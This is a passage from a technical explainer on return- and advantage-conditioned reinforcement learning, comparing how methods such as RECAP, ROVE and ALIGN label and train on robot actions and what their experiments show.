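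Sometimes no target return makes the model reliably choose the best option. In another of their examples, a good option gives a return of 1 with probability 1 − ε, a poor one gives 1 with probability ε, and the recorded agent chose the good option only a fraction ε of the time. With ε = 0.05, conditioning on a return of 1 leads the model to pick each option half the time, for an average return of 0.5 instead of the possible 0.95. If each round trains only on the latest episodes, another round of conditioning raises the share of the good option to 95%. Repetition helps here because the option that succeeds more often also has the higher average return.

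Paster, McIlraith and Ba described the same weakness of the Decision Transformer in *You Can't Count on Luck* (2022). Russo cites their finding that conditioning on very high returns can lower average performance, and measures when this happens. In his example, an agent can pull any of 100 levers. One lever reliably pays about 0.9. The other 99 average 0.5, but their payments tend to be close to either 0 or 1. If "success" means a payment above 0.8, the reliable lever succeeds 92% of the time and a typical volatile one 29%. Raising the threshold to 0.99 changes these figures to 1.5% and 6.4%, so conditioning on success now favours the volatile levers. In this example, moderately high thresholds improve on the original policy and extreme ones make it worse.

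Russo also gives a labelling rule that avoids the problem. It scales the returns to lie between 0 and 1, then labels each episode a success with probability equal to its scaled return. Conditioning on this label never lowers the average return. In the example with the safe option and the gamble, 60% of safe episodes and 20% of gambles are labelled successes. The conditioned agent plays safe 75% of the time and averages 50, and another round raises these to 90% and 56. Progress is slower, because many good episodes get the wrong label. Another remedy is to label each action with its average return. Every gamble would then be labelled 20, and a request for 60 would lead to the safe option. This requires estimating the average, which is also the starting point for conditioning on advantage.

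None of this arises when a language model writes a single reply and a fixed function scores it. Adding a token to a text always gives the same longer text, and the same reply always gets the same score. The model samples its tokens at random, but this randomness comes from the model rather than its environment, so training can teach it to repeat those choices. Luck affects the score again if the reward model is noisy, or if the episode includes things the model doesn't control, such as a user's answers or the results of a web search.

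### When the loop repeats

Brandfonbrener and colleagues analyse a single round of training. Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues (2025) study an agent that trains repeatedly on its own episodes in *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*. They assume finitely many states and actions, unlimited samples and an exact fit. Each command consists of a goal, which can be a return, and a number of steps. They measure success by the probability that the agent achieves the goal in that number of steps.

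They prove that the loop converges to an optimal policy for following commands in a deterministic environment. If the environment is slightly random, the success rate after any fixed number of rounds approaches its deterministic value as the randomness shrinks to zero. From the second round on, however, a tiny change in the environment can abruptly change the agent's actions in some states, although this does not cause a jump in the success rate near a deterministic environment.

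Their results for unlimited repetition are less complete. They prove stability near deterministic environments in two special cases, one of which requires the deterministic environment to have a single optimal policy. They also prove it without such restrictions for a modified loop that mixes a small share of uniformly random actions into the policy after every round. Online Decision Transformer similarly keeps the agent's actions varied during training.

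These guarantees disappear in environments that are far from deterministic. Štrupl and colleagues give an example in which the success rate jumps when the environment's probabilities change by an arbitrarily small amount. A nearly correct estimate of the environment could therefore be misleading about how the agent will perform. They also cite earlier work showing that, in random environments, a round can make the policy worse and the loop may not converge to an optimal one.

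The theorems assume that commands come from the same distribution in every round. Srivastava and colleagues' algorithm instead draws its commands from the best stored episodes, so the distribution shifts as the agent improves. The proofs address whether an agent can achieve the returns it is asked for, but do not establish whether asking for higher and higher returns eventually leads to the highest one.

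## Advantage labels in robot learning

Since late 2025, several robotics groups have trained large models on relative labels while the underlying dataset keeps growing, as in Quark. Each label marks a single action, rather than a whole text, as better or worse than expected from the state the robot was in.

### Comparing an action with its own starting point

Suppose a robot gets a reward of −1 for every time step until it finishes folding a box. A value function is a network that predicts the return from the current state, which here is minus the number of steps left. If it predicts 3,000 steps left now and 2,930 left after the next 50, the robot got 70 steps closer to finishing in 50 steps, so the advantage is +20. If it predicts 2,970 left after those 50 steps, the robot got only 30 steps closer, so the advantage is −20.

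A robot whose expected remaining steps fall from 400 to 330 also gets +20, so actions on a nearly finished box are not favored over actions on a flat sheet. Ranking actions by the return that followed them would put most late actions in successful episodes above most early ones. For text, ranking replies within each prompt solves the same problem, but it requires many replies to one prompt. A robot almost never sees the same state twice, so the value function has to estimate the expected return from each state.

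Subtracting the expected return removes differences between states in average difficulty, but not in spread. Suppose half the data come from a routine state, where advantages have a standard deviation of 1, and half from a delicate state, where the standard deviation is 3. If both distributions are normal with mean zero, a single threshold that labels 40% of all actions positive labels 35% of those in the routine state positive and 45% of those in the delicate state. If the threshold labels only 10% of all actions positive, the shares are 0.5% and 19.5%, so nearly all the positive labels come from the delicate state.

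### How RECAP works

The best-known system comes from the company Physical Intelligence. π*0.6 (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) introduced a training method called RECAP and the robot model the paper is named after. The robot model is a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into motor commands. It combines a 4-billion-parameter vision-language model with an 860-million-parameter network for actions.

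A smaller network serves as the value function. People judge whether each episode succeeded, and a failed episode gets a large penalty on top of the −1 per step. The value function learns from the returns that actually followed each stored state. Both networks first train on tens of thousands of hours of human demonstrations from many robots. After some ordinary fine-tuning on demonstrations of one task, a round has four steps:

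1. Run the current policy on real robots and add the episodes to the task's dataset. In some episodes, an expert takes over by remote control to correct mistakes.
2. Retrain the value function on all the task's data so far, starting from its pretrained checkpoint.
3. Compute each stored action's advantage, looking 50 steps ahead. Label it "Advantage: positive" if it exceeds the task's threshold and "Advantage: negative" otherwise. The expert's corrections always get the positive label.
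4. Retrain the policy on all the data, again from its pretrained checkpoint, with the label as part of the text input. Leave the label out 30% of the time, so that the model also learns to act without one.

On the robot, the input always contains the positive label.

The threshold is a percentile, so the label is relative. According to the paper's appendix, about 30% of each task's demonstration data counted as positive in pretraining. (The main text describes this threshold as the 30th percentile of predicted values, which seems to imply that about 70% was positive.) In fine-tuning, Amin and colleagues generally set the threshold so that about 40% of each round's rollouts had a positive advantage. For folding T-shirts and shorts, which the policy already did reliably but slowly, they lowered the share to about 10%. In terms of equal-sized bins, these shares correspond to K = 2.5 and K =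 10.

The expected return also changes. As better episodes enter the dataset, the value function might predict 2,600 steps instead of 3,000, and 2,545 instead of 2,930. The advantage of the same action would then fall from +20 to +5. Old demonstrations slow this shift, just as old texts do in a pool that keeps everything.

Unlike in Quark, a policy restarted from the pretrained checkpoint has never trained on the previous round's labels, so the only outdated meaning of "positive" it has to unlearn is the one from pretraining. Amin and colleagues found that restarting helped avoid drift over several rounds, but they give no figures for training without restarts.

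### Results over two rounds

The main measure was throughput, the number of successful completions per hour. Adding the robots' own experience and the corrections more than doubled throughput for making espresso and folding varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate. Success rates exceeded 90% on every task except folding varied laundry, which was tested with a button-up shirt, one of the hardest items.

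Amin and colleagues followed two tasks over two rounds. For T-shirts and shorts, they collected 300 episodes per round without corrections. The success rate passed 90% after the first round, the second round mainly made the robot faster, and throughput rose by 50% overall. For assembling boxes, they added 600 autonomous episodes and 360 with corrections in each round. Throughput fell after the first round, then rose to twice its starting level after the second. The success rate improved in both rounds, so the drop in throughput must have come from slower attempts.

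In another test, the robot had to fold a shirt with the collar facing up, from a starting position where the earlier policy often got this wrong. After two rounds, it succeeded 97% of the time. The main text presents this as learning without human corrections, but the appendix lists 658 correction episodes for the same experiment. The discrepancy matters because corrections always get a positive advantage label, whatever the value function predicts.

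The paper also compares RECAP with two other ways of using the same data on the T-shirt task. Advantage-weighted regression (AWR) uses no label and instead gives actions with higher advantage more weight in training. It reached a reasonable success rate but produced a slower policy. PPO was stable only when each update stayed very close to the old policy, and it too fell far short of RECAP's throughput. This setting was hard for PPO, which normally relies on fresh samples from the current policy, because real robots can't supply them every few updates. AWR started from a model pretrained without advantage labels, so the gap between AWR and RECAP may partly reflect pretraining. None of the experiments tests whether a moving threshold works better than a fixed one.

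### Why conditioning should improve the policy

*Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator* (Frans, Park and colleagues, 2025) makes the theoretical case. Let π_ref be the reference policy that produced the data, and let A(s, a) be the advantage of action a in state s, measured against π_ref. Multiplying each action's probability under π_ref by a weight w(A), then rescaling, gives a new policy. The weight must never be negative and never fall as A rises. A sharp threshold is one such weight, equal to 1 above the cut and 0 below it.

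In any state, the average advantage of the reference policy's own actions is zero, by definition. For the new policy it is

average of w(A) · A, divided by the average of w(A),

with both averages taken over the reference policy's actions. This can't be negative, because the larger weights go to the larger advantages. A standard identity in reinforcement learning completes the argument: the difference in expected return between two policies equals the sum of these advantages over the states that the new policy visits. If no term is negative, the new policy is at least as good as the reference.

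In RECAP, the reference is a mixture of human operators and all the earlier policies, and it changes every round. The guarantee compares the new policy with that mixture, not with the latest policy. If half the episodes come from people who succeed 60% of the time and half from a policy that succeeds 90% of the time, the mixture succeeds 75% of the time. A new policy that succeeds 80% of the time would satisfy the guarantee but be worse than the previous policy.

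The proof also needs exact advantages, an exact fit, and at least one action above the threshold in every state. Forcing corrections to be positive breaks the rule that the weight depends on the advantage. Luck also breaks it, because RECAP computes an advantage from what happened in one episode. In the earlier choice between a safe return of 60 and a gamble on 100, the recorded average is 40, so the advantage in a single episode is +20 for the safe option, +60 for a won gamble and −40 for a lost gamble. With a threshold of zero, the conditioned agent gambles one time in six and averages 53. With a threshold that accepts only the top 10%, it always gambles, as it did under the top-bin label with K = 10. RECAP's value function averages over luck after the 50-step window but not within it, so strict thresholds are riskier in tasks where chance matters.

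### Guidance weights above 1

A model that can act both with and without the label can exaggerate the difference between the two. For a guidance weight β, the target policy is proportional to

π(a | s) · ( π(a | s, positive) / π(a | s) )^β.

At β = 1, this is the ordinary labelled policy. By Bayes' rule, the ratio is proportional to the action's chance of a positive label, so β is an exponent on that chance. The exponent has no effect if the chance is always 0 or 1, but it does if labels are noisy. If two equally common actions have chances of 90% and 60%, like the two designs in the CbAS example, their shares are 60% and 40% at β = 1, and 69% and 31% at β = 2.

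The action network generates motion by starting from random noise and following a learned velocity towards a plausible action. To apply guidance, it computes the velocity with and without the label and extrapolates along the difference. Amin and colleagues warn that high guidance weights push actions to the edge of what the model has learned, which can make the robot move too aggressively. They rely mostly on the threshold to make the policy selective, and suggest weights of 1.5 to 2.5 where guidance helps.

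### What later systems changed

Three systems from 2026 kept advantage conditioning but applied it differently. Sala Sisó, Silvério and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap*, adapted RECAP to a humanoid robot that restocks bags of chips. *ROVE* (2026), from XPENG Robotics and several universities, also trains a humanoid, but it allows for mistakes in human corrections. Memmel, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *D&A*, used an off-the-shelf vision-language model to score progress in robot videos and computed advantages from those scores.

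| System | What counts as positive | Human corrections | Starting point of each round |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amin and colleagues | About 40% of new rollouts, or 10% on one task | Always positive | Pretrained checkpoint |
| Sala Sisó and colleagues | 40% of the dataset | Always positive | Pretrained checkpoint |
| *ROVE* | Above the 70th percentile | Labelled like other actions | Previous policy |
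| Memmel and colleagues | High return relative to the dataset average | None | One round only |

Repeated rounds of training may make a robot's performance worse. The chip-restocking robot's success rate rose from 32% to 42% after one round, then fell to 22% after the second, with 50 trials each time. Chance could easily explain the rise, but the 20-point fall is larger than chance would usually produce. Sala Sisó and colleagues suspect that the robot's own episodes came to dominate the dataset and narrowed the behavior it could learn. Restarting from a checkpoint doesn't prevent this, because the new policy still trains on the accumulated data. They suggest keeping a fixed share of human demonstrations in the training data.

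Training on the labels also made this robot stop after one bag. A placed bag counts as a finished task and has the highest value, so turning back to fetch another looks like a loss of progress and gets a negative label. The original policy had restocked up to four bags in a row, but after either round of refinement the robot restocked only one.

*ROVE* improved more steadily over three rounds. Success rose from 45% to 80% at erasing a whiteboard (20 trials per policy) and from 56.7% to 86.7% at putting bread into a toaster (30 trials per policy). Each later round continued from the previous policy, but with a tenth of the first round's learning rate and the vision-language part frozen. Restarting is therefore not required for steady improvement and does not guarantee it.

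People who take over a humanoid in an awkward pose often hesitate or pull its hand back before they make progress. A method that imitated all the corrections did worse on both tasks than the policy trained only on demonstrations. ROVE places a penalty at the end of this adjustment phase and uses a value function to grade the actions. The value function is deliberately optimistic, giving more weight to outcomes above its prediction than to those below. ROVE did better on average than its own implementation of RECAP, but the two differed in both the value function and the treatment of corrections, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of either.

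ROVE's guidance extrapolates from the negatively labelled policy to the positively labelled one, instead of starting from the unlabelled policy, so the same weight changes the policy more. In the example where the two actions have 90% and 60% chances of a positive label, a weight of 2 gives the better action a share of 90%, compared with 69% under RECAP's formula.

Memmel and colleagues subtract the dataset's average return from every return, which brings back the problem that advantages were meant to solve. Their return measures the progress still to come, so with little discounting, a good final movement that takes a task from 90% to 100% has a return of 0.1. A movement at the start of a failed episode that eventually reaches 30% has a return of 0.3 and ranks higher. The labels still helped when a robot had to move a book into a box. Ordinary fine-tuning on successful but partly inefficient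 episodes gave 20% success, and they report an improvement of 80%, apparently in percentage points. The experiment had only one task, so differences in difficulty between tasks couldn't affect the ranking.

### Continuous advantage values

A positive or negative label, like any single threshold, discards the size of the advantage. Zhou and Levine (2026) condition on the advantage value itself in *Reinforcement Learning via Advantage Guidance*, and show why the obvious way of doing this often fails.

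The first difficulty is that a requested number is a target to match. Suppose the label is the advantage plus normal noise with variance σ². Guidance with weight w towards a requested value y multiplies an action's probability by

exp( −w · (y − A)² / (2σ²) ).

If the request is 1, an action with an advantage of 2 gets the same factor as one with an advantage of 0. Zhou and Levine instead use the difference between a high request, y₊, and a low one, y₋. The squared terms in A cancel, and up to a constant the factor becomes

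exp( w · A · (y₊ − y₋) / σ² ),

which always grows with the advantage. This is the form of the best policy under a KL penalty.

The second difficulty is that the label may have little effect on the policy's actions. On 20 simulated tasks, changing the label from the 10th to the 90th percentile altered a standard conditioned policy's actions less than half as much as changing the random noise did. A dataset usually contains only one action per state, so it rarely shows how the action should change with the label. Zhou and Levine sample additional actions from an unlabelled policy, score them with the value function, and train on those too. A separate network learns only the correction that the label adds to the unlabelled policy.

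They also standardise advantages within each state, using the sampled actions to estimate the mean and spread. This removes the imbalance between the routine state and the delicate one, and it worked better than standardising over a batch or the whole dataset. The full method outperformed earlier ones, including that of Frans and colleagues, on 26 simulated tasks with ten random seeds each. All the experiments used fixed datasets, so they don't show what happens when the policy's own episodes enter the data. The additional actions also make the method depend more on the value function, which has to score movements that no robot has tried.

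### Wrong labels and weak labels

Few studies check the labels themselves. In *ALIGN*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) had people mark the start of every retry and failure in 250 held-out episodes per task. They counted the 20 frames after a retry and the 30 after a failure as negative, and all other frames as positive. They then tested RECAP-style labels, made by thresholding differences between a value function's predictions.

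On a bowl-stacking task, these labels had a precision of 98.1% and a recall of 71.1%. Nearly every frame with a positive label was good, but 29% of the good frames got a negative label. On a key-hanging task, precision was 91.4% and recall was 85.8%.

Wang and colleagues attribute such errors to noise in the value predictions, but the quota may explain most of them on the bowl task. They set the quota to label the top 70% of frames positive. If that share was the same in the held-out episodes, the reported figures imply that about 97% of the frames were truly good. Even a perfect ranking could then have labelled only about 72% of the good frames positive. Labelling every frame positive would then have given about 97% precision, only slightly below the reported 98.1%.

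ALIGN replaces the quota with a classifier that takes two frames 50 apart and predicts whether they show more than 30 frames' worth of normal progress, which it learns from ordinary demonstrations. This method is closer to a fixed threshold, and it labelled only about 4% to 6% of the training frames negative. Recall on the bowl task rose to 79.2%, with a precision of 97.7%.

ALIGN also changes how the label enters the policy. RECAP adds the label to the text input, so it must pass through the language model before it affects the motion. ALIGN feeds it directly into every layer of the action network. The table shows success rates over 30 trials per task.

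| Labels | Where the label enters | Bowl stacking | Key hanging |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 50.0% | 3.3% |
| Thresholded values | Text input | 50.0% | 26.7% |
| Classifier | Text input | 70.0% | 40.0% |
| Classifier | Every action layer | 90.0% | 56.7% |

Because there were so few trials, Wang and colleagues don't claim to have shown that the two changes help independently. The better labels also change the share of positives, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of accuracy from that of the quota. But the last two rows fit Zhou and Levine's finding that a correct label can go largely unused.

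### Conditioning, filtering and weighting compared

Conditioning keeps bad data under a negative label, whereas filtering discards it and weighting reduces its influence. Wang and colleagues compared conditioning with filtering by the same classifier in a test of opening a wardrobe door. Conditioning succeeded in 86% of 50 trials and filtering in 76%, a difference that could be due to chance.

A larger comparison is less favourable to any single method. In *What Matters in Quality-Aware VLA Pretraining*, Yan, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained three robot models on 5,000 human demonstrations in simulation, fine-tuned them and tested each version 1,200 times across 24 tasks. They scored the demonstrations by progress towards the goal. For conditioning, they divided the scores across the whole dataset into five equal-sized bins, as Quark does. Filtering kept the top half, and weighting gave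 more influence to actions that made more progress.

Conditioning with the better of two progress scores and one label per episode raised average success for all three models: from 57.4% to 58.0% for π0.5, from 5.1% to 8.8% for SmolVLA and from 25.8% to 27.8% for X-VLA. But for X-VLA, filtering beat conditioning in all four matched settings, and for π0.5, weighting did about as well as conditioning. With three training seeds per model, conditioning beat ordinary training in six of nine comparisons, tied in one and lost in two. On a real robot, conditioning succeeded in 78 of 240 trials, compared with 76 for ordinary pretraining on the same data.

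These results don't reproduce RECAP's large lead over weighting, likely in part because the data differed. Yan and colleagues used human demonstrations that were sometimes inefficient, while RECAP's dataset also contained the robot's own failures, so there was more bad behavior for labels to distinguish. The benchmark also has no repeated rounds, and its labels rank progress across the dataset instead of comparing actions from the same state.

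Yan and colleagues' most consistent result was that a label carrying no information improved fine-tuning. After pretraining with the five quality labels, they fine-tuned the models on new demonstrations, either without labels or with the top label on every one. The constant label gave better results in 15 of 18 comparisons across models, seeds and ways of testing. They suggest that keeping the label in the input during fine-tuning helps the model retain the response to it that it learned in pretraining. A constant token also made a large difference in Quark's experiments, but for no obvious reason.
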